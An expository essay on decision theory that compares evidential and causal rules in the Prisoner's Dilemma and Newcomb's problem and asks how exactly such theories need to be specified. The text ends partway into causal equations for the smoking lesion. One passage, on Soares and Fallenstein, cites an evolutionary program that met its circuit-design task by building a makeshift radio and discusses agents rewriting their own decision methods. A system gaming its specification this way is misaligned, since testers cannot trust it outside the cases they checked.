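# Informal and Formal Specification of Decision Theories in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem

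## The two problems and what it means to specify a decision procedure

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. *A* decision theory is one general account of this, meant to pick out the best option in any choice. Rival theories agree on most everyday choices but differ on two short puzzles, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

Writers often say that a decision theory "cooperates" in the Prisoner's Dilemma or "takes one box" in Newcomb's problem. This makes sense only if the theory is definite enough to yield an answer, and theories differ greatly in how definite they are. Some consist of a few considered judgements about particular cases, others are formulas, and a few are close to computer programs. Decision theorists disagree about how exact a theory needs to be.

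### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both receive token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

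The payoffs below replace the prison terms with numbers, where higher is better. They come from *Decision Theories* (2012), a primer by a LessWrong forum member writing as orthonormal.

| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya cooperates** | 50 each | Tanya 10, Cinque 70 |
| **Tanya defects** | Tanya 70, Cinque 10 | 30 each |

The argument for defecting is that Tanya gets 20 more by defecting, whatever Cinque does. If Cinque cooperates, she gets 70 by defecting and 50 by cooperating. If Cinque defects, she gets 30 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. Defecting therefore *dominates* cooperating, which means that it does better in every case. Cinque can reason the same way, so both defect and get 30 each, although both would prefer the 50 each they would get by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither player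 can gain by changing only their own move. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first ran the game as an experiment in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists.

There is also an argument for cooperating, but it depends on how the players are related. Suppose that Tanya and Cinque are psychological twins who know they think alike, and that Tanya is 90% confident that Cinque will do whatever she does. Her expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 if she cooperates and 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 34 if she defects. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever she is more than 75% confident that their choices will match. The argument fails against a stranger whose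 choice has no connection with hers, so we can't say whether a theory cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma without specifying who the other player is.

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced philosophers to the second puzzle and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. The chooser faces a being that is remarkably good at predicting choices. As far as the chooser knows, the being has never been wrong about the chooser's own decisions and has often been right about other people in the same situation. There are two boxes, a transparent one containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque one. The chooser may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The being has already put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing.

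| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing dominates because, whether or not the money is there, the chooser leaves with 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes. Expected value, however, favors one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing yields 900,000 dollars on average and two-boxing yields 101,000. One-boxing has the higher average whenever this accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

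According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978 and David Lewis in 1979 observed that a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins is a Newcomb problem for each player. If the players are Tanya and Cinque, Cinque's move plays the role of the prediction for Tanya, because her choice is good evidence about that move but doesn't influence it.

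### Credence, utility and the two rules

Two quantities appear in nearly all theories of this kind. A *credence* is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A *utility* is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains with holidays how one might measure it. Somebody prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and offer a lottery between those two as an alternative to Bangkok. If the person is indifferent when the lottery gives a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but the relative distances are not. (The sums above treat each dollar as one unit of utility, which is a simplification.)

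The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that the outcome will follow if the agent takes the option. All sides of the debate accept the multiplication but disagree about what "if" means in this definition.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an option by how good the outcome is likely to be, given the news that the agent chose it. For an option A and the possible states of the world S,

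EDT: value of A = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Here Σ is the sum over all states, u is utility, and P(S | A) is the credence in S conditional on A, which probability theory defines as P(S and A) divided by P(A). Taking one box is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so the evidential rule favours one-boxing. It also favours cooperating with a sufficiently similar twin.

Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an option by what choosing it would bring about. One common version replaces the conditional credence with a credence in a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would happen if something were the case that may not be:

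CDT: value of A = Σ P(if A were done, S would hold) × u(A and S)

Since the prediction has already been made, taking one box rather than two would not change it. If p is the chooser's credence that the million is there, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing is better for every p. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, if p is instead the credence that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 10 + 40p and defecting is worth 30 + 40p, so defecting is better for every p. These calculations restate the dominance argument in terms of expected value.

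Causal theorists have a good motive for the change. They think a decision should aim to produce good outcomes, not signs of them. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, for example, the result is evidence that the next toss will also be heads, but it doesn't cause that. When critics object that one-boxers end up rich, causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They can grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are full. We therefore also need to settle whether a theory assesses acts or dispositions before we apply it.

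"CDT" also refers to several formulas. The one above is problematic for chancy events, because there may be no fact about whether a coin *would* land heads if tossed. Lewis avoided such counterfactuals by dividing the agent's credence among complete hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on the agent's acts. The versions agree in ordinary cases and in Newcomb's problem, but they can disagree where their background assumptions fail.

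### Verdicts, rules and procedures

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam to show how a dominance argument can go wrong. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the result as already fixed, when studying changes his chance of passing.

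A friend might tell him to study and give a reason. This is a *verdict*. A person with good sense could list many verdicts, for exams, umbrellas and opaque boxes, and might be right about all of them, but the list would give guidance on other cases only by analogy.

A different friend might offer a *rule*: choose the option with the greater expected utility, using your chance of passing if you study and your chance of passing if you don't. The rule covers every choice but does not say how to estimate these chances. Suppose (the figures are invented) that passing has a utility of 100 and studying has a utility of −10. Last year, 90% of the students who studied passed, compared with 50% of those who did not. Studying then has an expected utility of 80, and not studying has 50. But keen students study more and would mostly have passed anyway. A teacher who knows this student well estimates that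 studying would raise his chance only from 80% to 85%, which gives studying an expected utility of 75 and not studying 80. Both calculations follow the rule, but they give different answers because it does not specify what "if you study" means or which students should count as evidence.

A *procedure* closes the gap. It might tell the student to take last year's register and keep only the students whose earlier grades were within five points of his own. He then computes the pass rate among those who studied for more than ten hours and the pass rate among the rest, multiplies each by 100, and subtracts 10 from the result for studying. The procedure returns the option with the larger number, or "study" if there is a tie. Any person or computer with the register will get the same answer. Specifying a method exactly lets us find out what it leads to, but doesn't make it correct. The answer here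 may still be poor, because the cut-offs of five points and ten hours are arbitrary.

Two people may reach different answers in Newcomb's problem because each has left part of the problem itself vague. To reduce this vagueness, Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* stipulates that the visible box burns up if the chooser leaves it behind, so that nobody else can collect the money, and that the predictor never plays with the same person twice. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, David Wolpert and Gregory Benford hold that each side finds its answer obvious because the two sides have filled in the missing details differently.

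The rule may also be vague, as it is whenever it relies on an unexplained "would". Even if the problem and the rule are both clear, it may be unclear how the agent forms the beliefs that the rule uses. For example, a predictor could be 90% accurate because it scans the chooser's brain in detail, or because it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the chooser's profession, 90% of whom take one box. In the second case, the million is there whatever the chooser does, so the choice gives no evidence about it, and an agent who follows EDT and knows how the predictor works will take both boxes.

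### How exact a theory has to be

The primer takes an exacting line in its definition. A decision theory, on its account, is an algorithm for making decisions, with the agent's knowledge and goals as inputs and an action or plan as output. A chess program is a simple example. So is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight ahead or tumbles in a random direction, and tumbles more often when its surroundings are getting worse. The primer goes on to list what a better theory than CDT should achieve:

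- It should be at least as easy to formalize as CDT.
- Its answers should be at least as good as those of CDT, and always right in one-player games.
- It should reach mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with some agents against whom CDT leads to mutual defection. It should not cooperate with a defector, and arguably it should defect against a player who would cooperate regardless.
- It should lead to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.
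- It should be reasonably simple, without a collection of ad hoc rules.

In the comments, a reader objected to the word "algorithm" because most decision theories do not say how to carry out the computation, and the computation they imply is usually infeasible in practice. For example, the ideal chess player would have to search the entire tree of possible games. The objection is sound, and the primer partly concedes it by describing CDT as a class of theories and adding that nobody can say in full generality how a causal decision theorist will decide. Orthonormal gives an example in reply to another comment. Some CDT agents treat another player as an uncertain feature of the environment and assign credences to the player's moves, while others treat the player as an unknown and look for a Nash equilibrium. Both kinds satisfy the definition of CDT, but they will sometimes choose differently.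 In the same discussion, orthonormal calls EDT hard to predict as well, because its answer depends on which reference class the agent belongs to, and nobody knows how to formalize that.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) makes the fullest case for formality. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep very capable AI systems in line with human interests. Soares and Fallenstein hold that someone who cannot formally state what it means to find the best decision in theory is probably not ready to construct heuristics that try to find it in practice. They argue that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about behaviour in situations that no tester imagined. They cite an evolutionary program that was given the task of designing an oscillating circuit and turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio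 that picked up signals from nearby computers. To trust a system in unforeseen conditions, they argue, one needs to know why its method should lead to good decisions, and that requires an exact account of what a good decision is.

Neither EDT nor CDT meets this standard. If the agent is a deterministic program and the description of the world is accurate enough to settle what it will do, every other option has probability zero, and EDT's conditional credences are undefined because they require dividing by zero. Adding a little randomness does not solve the problem. If an agent would take the best option only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, then taking that option is evidence of damage, and EDT may rate it badly for that reason. CDT requires a causal diagram in which the agent's action is a single item. But a real machine's action comes from many transistors, some of which may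 overheat if it thinks too long, and Soares and Fallenstein find no agreed way to draw the boundary around the action.

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows a problem with leaving the choice of decision method to the machine, even though the machine has every incentive to improve its own methods. Suppose a CDT agent is going to face an exact copy of itself. If it can rewrite its decision method before the copying, the copy will inherit the change, so rewriting itself to cooperate yields 50 instead of 30, and CDT favours the rewrite. If it can do so only after the copying, neither agent's rewrite affects the other, so CDT favours leaving the method alone, and each agent gets 30. The agent has the same preferences in both cases but draws its counterfactuals from a different moment, so "maximize expected utility" cannot be the whole instruction.

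Soares and Fallenstein expect that the ideal process could not run at all. They accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical method for making it. One procedure they write out searches for mathematical proofs of what would follow from each policy. It needs an oracle that can tell whether a search will ever end, and no computer can do that for every search. They also report that the procedure gives wrong answers in some simple cases, and that no satisfactory formal account of the relevant counterfactuals yet exists.

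The opposing view is that judgements about well-described cases come first and theories must fit them. Its supporters can cite the practice of decision theorists themselves. In one version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais made famous, there are 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain 2,400 dollars to a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many of the same people prefer 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets to 2,400 dollars on 34. No assignment of utilities makes both preferences maximize expected utility, yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people see nothing irrational in holding both. Richard Jeffrey, whose theory is the standard formal version of EDT, acknowledged that one of his own axioms was "justified by our antecedent belief in the plausibility of the result" he wanted to derive.

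Some of the primer's readers argued similarly. One defended ad hoc adjustment on the grounds that people often have to invent a heuristic on the spot, without a good model of the world, so someone convinced that the predictor works as described can amend the usual formula for that case. Another denied that a decision theory should produce "the right" result in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This reader held that the dominance argument is sound and that anyone who dislikes the outcome should change the players' utilities so that they care about each other. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is better for Tanya whatever Cinque does if she gives his payoff more than half the weight of her own. But she is then no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if the numbers in the table already include everything she cares about, the proposal does not resolve the puzzle.

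Some researchers on the formal side doubt that more theory is strictly necessary. Benson-Tilsen, in *Desiderata for decision theory*, finds it plausible that human judgement, suitably amplified, could settle the philosophical problems well enough for designing AI systems. He still thinks a mathematical theory is worth pursuing, partly because it may take a long time to find. He considers the leading newer proposals, timeless and updateless decision theory, real progress but "underspecified", since both depend on counterfactuals about logical facts, such as what a given program outputs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a similar alternative, letting the machine work out what decision theory people would have wanted on reflection, but they object that one would first have to trust the machine to make that decision well.

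The informal and formal approaches need each other. Judgement is a poor way to settle Newcomb's problem, because competent people read the same description and judge differently. But the formalizers need some way to tell a good formula from a bad one, and two of the primer's five requirements are verdicts on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem, fixed before anyone writes the formula.

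## Whether the story of Newcomb's problem fixes an answer

Nozick told his story briefly and left out much of what someone would need to stage it. He gave no figure for the being's accuracy, saying only that the chooser has "enormous confidence" in the being and believes that its prediction will "almost certainly" be correct. He did not explain how the being predicts, remarking only that "one might tell a longer story". He did set aside influence backwards in time, so the choice cannot alter the prediction. In an endnote, he added that if the being predicts that the chooser will consciously randomize, for instance by flipping a coin, it leaves the opaque box empty.

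Readers have to decide for themselves how the being predicts, what its success rate measures and how much the chooser knows about either. Depending on these details, EDT recommends taking one box or two, and the same may be true of CDT.

### What the success rate measures

Suppose that the predictor is right with probability R about people who take one box, and with the same probability about people who take both. For EDT, the options are then worth

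One box: R × 1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The expected payoffs of one-boxing and two-boxing are equal at R = 0.5005, the threshold already given for these prizes. If the visible box held a tenth as much as the full opaque box, the threshold would rise to 0.55.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6, although the expected value under EDT is then 600,000 dollars for taking one box and 401,000 for taking both. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks that many people would still take only one.

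R in these formulas is the chance that the predictor foresaw a choice, given that the player makes it. "Right 90% of the time" need not mean that R is 90%. Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* reports a proof by the philosopher Isaac Levi that R can differ from the reverse conditional probability, the chance that the player makes a choice given that the predictor expected it. For example, 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to take one box may do so, even though it foresaw the choice of far fewer than 90% of those who take one box. The table gives invented figures for three predictors, each of which predicts the choices of 900 out of 1,000 players correctly.

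| Predictor | Correct predictions of one-boxing | Correct predictions of two-boxing | One-boxers who find the million | Two-boxers who find the million | EDT value: one box / both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | $900,000 / $101,000 |
| Cautious | 9 of 10 | 891 of 990 | 9 of 108 | 1 of 892 | $83,333 / $2,121 |
| Constant | none made | 900 of 1,000 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | $0 / $1,000 |

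Whichever choice the cautious predictor forecasts, it is right 90% of the time, yet only one in twelve of the people who take one box find the million. EDT still favours one box, but at much worse odds. The constant predictor always forecasts two-boxing and is usually right because nine in ten players take both boxes. Against this predictor, EDT too favours both boxes. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first understood the puzzle this way. He thought nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right 90% of the time by always forecasting two-boxing.

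Levi concluded that the problem, as stated, has no determinate solution. Neal replies that it is natural to require the predictor to be equally accurate for both choices, since this measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people make each choice. Schmidtz and Wright adopt the same requirement as the standard reading. This is a reasonable way to complete the story, but someone told only that the predictor is nearly always right cannot yet calculate EDT's answer.

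EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers add up to more than 1.001, so the two accuracies need not be equal. Neal considers a predictor that is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. Taking one box then has an expected value of 200,000 dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 101,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, even though this gives up the visible 1,000 dollars and carries an 80% chance of getting nothing. Neal wonders whether supporters of EDT would really make that choice.

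### Two games in one story

Schmidtz and Wright show how the two answers can come from two tables of the same choice. If the columns are the possible predictions, taking both boxes dominates. If the columns are instead "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken", taking one box yields 1,000,000 dollars or nothing, and taking both yields 1,000 or 1,001,000. Neither option dominates in this table, and a 90% chance that the predictor is correct favours taking one box. To choose between the tables, they ask whether the act influences what is in the opaque box. They would take both boxes if they knew that it did not. They would take one if they could not rule out such influence, or if they knew only that one-boxers average 900,000 dollars and two-boxers roughly 100,000.

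Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, write out the different games that they think one-boxers and two-boxers are analysing. (Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said that he would take only the opaque box and asked why anyone would fight a God-like being.) They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. With y for the player's choice and g for the prediction, each starts from a different way of factoring the same joint probability:

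Fearful: P(y and g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

Realist: P(y and g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Both equations hold for any pair of events, but the games differ in which factor each party controls. In Fearful's game the predictor sets P(g | y), which is its accuracy, and the player sets P(y). If the predictor is perfectly accurate, the player does best by taking one box with certainty, for 1,000,000 dollars. In Realist's game the predictor sets P(g), and the player sets P(y | g), which must be the same for both predictions because the player cannot see which one the predictor made. Taking both boxes then adds 1,000 dollars, whatever P(g) is.

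The games conflict because a player with Realist's freedom can undermine the accuracy that Fearful assumes. Suppose that the player takes both boxes three times in four, whatever the prediction, and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.6. The predictor is then right about 60% of the one-boxing choices and 40% of the two-boxing choices. These two figures always add up to 100% in Realist's game, while Fearful's predictor might be right about 90% of each kind of choice. Only a player who is certain to act one way avoids the conflict. Wolpert and Benford conclude that anyone posing the problem has to specify which game they mean. They call stipulating perfect accuracy a red herring, since the conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy.

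Neal objects that Realist's game discards the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's skill. The arithmetic supports him, because EDT takes one box only if the two accuracies add up to more than 1.001. In Realist's game they add up to 1, so EDT and CDT both take both boxes. Causal theorists also don't have to believe that choice and prediction are independent. They can accept that one-boxers usually find the million, but CDT does not condition its credences on the choice.

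Wolpert and Benford are still right that the story does not say what the player can vary while the rest stays fixed. They claim to resolve the matter without the notion of causality, but it comes back at exactly this point. By their own account, ordinary game theory could represent Fearful's game only by letting the player move first and the predictor respond, which contradicts the story. A causal theorist would reject Fearful's game for that reason. (Causal models, which represent such dependencies with arrows and equations, make the disagreement easier to state.)

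### The coin and the empty box

In both of these games the player chooses a probability, so flipping a coin is an ordinary move. In an endnote, Nozick stipulates that the predictor leaves the box empty if it predicts that the chooser will randomize. Neal finds this penalty unmotivated and compares it to a rule that the predictor leaves the box empty if the chooser uses logarithms.

However, letting players decide by coin changes what the predictor's accuracy means to the chooser. In Neal's example, half the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart forecasts one-boxing for the first and two-boxing for the second, so it predicts correctly for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing. The million is there however the coin lands,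 so EDT now favours taking both boxes.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a milder rule, in which the probability that the predictor fills the box equals the chooser's probability of taking only that box. EDT then recommends taking only that box with probability 1 and CDT with probability 0, so they still disagree, but the predictor may be right only half the time. Nozick's clause protects the stated accuracy by removing the incentive to randomize, though the clause looks arbitrary.

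### Conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem

Some philosophers have doubted that any situation could fit the description of Newcomb's problem. Neal quotes J. L. Mackie's 1977 claim that no conceivable kind of situation satisfies everything one would naturally read into the description. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez challenged those who think the problem counts against EDT to describe a case fully and explain convincingly how a rational chooser could come to have the required probabilities. He held that a case is of interest only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. In the same year James Joyce listed five conditions, which cover the examination of the chooser's brain, the filling of the boxes beforehand, the predictor's reliability and the chooser's freedom.

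Neal takes up Bermúdez's challenge with thirteen conditions of his own. The participants are human beings, and the population includes people who choose each way and people inclined to think carefully. The predictor is part of the physical world. It examines each participant, fills the boxes and cannot change them afterwards. The participant then has ample time to think and is free to reconsider. The predictor is equally accurate about both choices, and participants have good evidence of this. They care only about money, value each extra dollar equally and play once. (Repeated play would give them a reason to influence later predictions.)

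The hardest condition to meet concerns the chooser's private knowledge. If B is everything the chooser knows, then

P(prediction correct | one box and B) = P(prediction correct | both boxes and B) = R

A game-show story by the philosopher Christopher Viger and two co-authors fails this test. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99% of the time, asks a student only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, which she is. Her classmates scoff at a contestant who takes one box. The student takes both and finds the opaque box empty. As Neal points out, she could have worked out beforehand that it was empty. Taking only that box would have earned her nothing, so EDT also recommends taking both, although the story seems to mock two-boxers.

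### A predictor that could exist

Neal's realistic predictor sorts people into categories, which might combine place of birth, height, brain volume and whether someone has taken a philosophy course, and forecasts from statistics. It needs to know each category's share of the population and what proportion of its members take one box. Asking people what they would do is unreliable, so the predictor convinces a sample of people that they face a real predictor with some stated accuracy, and records their choices. If those choices don't allow it to reach that accuracy, it tries a lower figure on new people until the stated and achieved accuracies match. Neal admits that this deception requires flexible ethics and that the accuracy could in principle fall to 0.5, though he thinks this unlikely.

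In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always forecast the majority choice in each person's category, it would be right for 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make these accuracies equal, it forecasts one-boxing for everybody in the small category and for a random 13.9% of people in the large one. It is then right for about 77.0% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. In a second example, with three categories, the highest equal accuracy it can achieve for one-boxers and two-boxers is 70.7%.

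These figures are illustrations. The closest thing to a measurement comes from an experiment published in 1992 by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices. The program was fictitious, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using data from the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on others.

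The averages below follow from the two-category example.

| | Share of players | Who take one box | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large category | 80% | 5% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small category | 20% | 55% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | 15% | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Within each category, people who take both boxes get 1,000 dollars more than people who take one. Over the whole population they get far less, because most of them belong to the category for which the predictor usually leaves the opaque box empty.

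A participant's beliefs should depend on what she knows about this arrangement. If she knows her category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it, EDT takes both boxes, as it did with the predictor that went by profession. If she has no idea which category she is in, her probability that the prediction is right should equal the advertised accuracy. Neal also works through intermediate cases with an advertised accuracy of 0.7. If she knows that she is in a category containing 20% of people, but not how its members choose, her probability should be about 0.63. If she has a private trait that the predictor ignores and only a fifth of people share, the probability can drop to 0.56. In his most lopsided case, the probability is 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.287 if she takes both.

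That last case badly violates his condition, but EDT still values taking one box at 769,000 dollars and taking both at 714,000. The theories can therefore conflict even in cases that don't meet his definition of a genuine problem. He concedes that whether anyone could satisfy all his conditions is an empirical question, but for his purpose it is enough that people can imagine such a predictor without demons or future technology.

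### From a lesion to the boxes

Neal begins his argument for taking both boxes with a case on which he believes everyone agrees. Susan enjoys smoking. In her world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Most people think she should smoke, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. CDT also recommends smoking. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion, but its defenders reply with the tickle defence. They argue that Susan can feel her desire to smoke, from which she can already infer that she probably has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so EDT permits it.

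In Neal's next version of the case, everybody wants to smoke and knows the facts, but the lesion makes people tend to reason by a rule such as CDT, which tells them to smoke. No tickle reveals the lesion before they decide, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks smoking is still the right choice. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, considers this kind of lesion absurd, because a realistic one would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation. Neal answers that one can just as well imagine a world in which everyone has heard of it.

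His next step is an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most people in the population take one box, and otherwise leaves every box empty. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, and at first they consider these equally likely. A participant who sees herself as typical treats her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the boxes are full:

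0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

When R is 0.8, EDT values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But within a population, everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer. Neal points out that nobody can therefore object to two-boxing here on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer.

Neal then returns to the standard problem and imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. The predictor is 80% accurate, but the participant does not know how it makes its predictions. It might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Whatever links her choice to the prediction, taking both boxes adds 1,000 dollars. Neal infers that taking both boxes is also best when she does not know the link.

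### A predictor that simulates the chooser

Sorting people into categories cannot predict their choices with an accuracy like 0.9999. Neal argues that only a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts could do so. He assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which anything that works like a thinking mind is one, so the simulated participant is conscious. Someone deliberating in this version therefore cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one.

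If she is the real participant, taking one box costs her 1,000 dollars. If she is the simulation, her decision to take one box causes the predictor to put in the million. With equal credence in both, the causal advantage of one box is

½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500

So CDT takes one box, whatever the predictor's accuracy. EDT also takes one box, with an advantage of 999,000 × R for one-boxing. The result for CDT assumes that the participant would care about the real person's winnings even if she were the simulation. If she did not, only the case in which she is real would matter to her, and CDT would go back to taking both boxes.

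Randomizing can again be optimal in this version. If the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, participants do best by taking one box with probability 0.99983. Their expected gain over always taking one box is about eight cents.

Neal acknowledges that this might not count as a Newcomb problem, because the participant is no longer sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes. He also excludes artificial intelligences running on ordinary computers. A predictor could copy one exactly and run the copy first, but he doubts that the right choice for an AI is necessarily right for a human being. If the simulation case does count, CDT's answer to Nozick's story depends on how the being makes its predictions.

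### Whether common sense settles the matter

Neal hopes that once people picture a realistic predictor, it will be clear to everyone that they should take both boxes. The table of averages gives a reason to doubt this, because it describes one concrete predictor completely and each side can still cite accurate averages from it. A two-boxer uses the averages within each category, because choosing differently does not move anyone to another category. An EDT defender uses the bottom row, because a participant who does not know her category has to judge her prospects as a member of the whole population. More detail about church records or bowling scores would not settle which average should guide her.

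Neal's argument depends on the inference that a choice that is best under every possible set of causal links is also best when the links are unknown. This is the dominance argument with the added guarantee that the choice does not influence the boxes. EDT and CDT disagree about whether that guarantee is enough. Ahmed makes this objection to a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock, who imagined that a gene explains the predictor's success. A participant who took a genetic test would choose both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock concluded that she should choose both without the test. Ahmed answers that the test changes the problem, because her choice is evidence of what is in the box before the test but not after it. Assuming that this makes no difference amounts to assuming that EDT is false.

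Neal replies with the case in which the lesion affects decision rules. He thinks EDT would have people pay for a test and then smoke whatever it showed, which he considers clearly irrational. But EDT's formula does not obviously imply this. In the corresponding Newcomb case, suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time, half the players have each form of the gene, and buying a test for $500 is no evidence about which form one has. Taking one box without the test is worth $800,000, while buying the test and then taking both boxes is worth $500,500, so EDT recommends against buying the test. It would recommend against even a free test. Refusing a free test also looks odd, but it is a different fault from paying for useless information.

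His voting case appeals more strongly to common sense. A voter supports the liberal candidate, but she is also conscientious, and most conscientious people are conservative. She regards her decision to vote as evidence that other conscientious people will vote, but not as evidence about anyone else. EDT recommends that she stay at home, because her voting would be evidence of higher conservative turnout. Few people would accept that reason. An EDT defender can consistently accept it, but must then give up the claim that EDT merely describes sensible choice.

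Defenders of EDT also have a counterexample. Two-boxers object that a one-boxer could have won 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes, and Ahmed designed a two-stage game in which a follower of CDT could also have done better. The opaque box holds 100 dollars or nothing, and the visible box is empty. After choosing, the player must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins 25 dollars or loses 75, and a bet on "wrong" wins 75 or loses 25. If the predictor's accuracy is above 0.75, followers of both theories bet on "right" once they have chosen. But whatever the prediction was, taking one box and betting "right" pays 50 dollars less than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" pays 50 dollars less than taking one and betting "wrong".

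Neal answers that no statistical predictor could run this game. A CDT player who plans both stages together keeps changing her mind, because whichever choice she leans toward makes the other look better, so her final choice is as unpredictable as a coin flip. Only a simulation of her thinking could predict it. In that version, he finds that followers of both theories settle on taking one box and betting on "right", which earns them nearly 125 dollars. The reply is careful, but it relies on equilibrium calculations that are not common sense.

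Neal's paper relies very little on untutored judgement. His scenarios come with explicit probabilities, prior distributions and proofs, and are about as exact as a formal theorist could want. He counts only intuitions that survive a close look at related cases, and he attributes much one-boxing to what Shafir and Tversky call quasi-magical thinking. He also suspects that some people would take one box even in the impersonal problem. He suggests moving the debate to the case of the lesion that affects decision rules, which he thinks is the simplest one where the two theories differ, though Ahmed denies that such a case is possible.

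## Writing the causal and evidential rules as equations

Neal and Ahmed disagree about whether a lesion could change how a person decides, and their dispute is hard to follow without writing down what affects what. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, provides a way to do this using causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to tell causes from mere correlations. He uses the smoking lesion as his running example because he considers it relatively uncontroversial. His equations allow for smoking to cause cancer, as it does in reality, but the figures below follow the usual story, in which smoking is a sign of the lesion and does not cause cancer.

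### Four equations for the smoking lesion

Let G be the lesion, A smoking and Y cancer, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let U be the person's utility.

G := f_G(ε_G)

A := f_A(G, ε_A)

Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y)

U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U)

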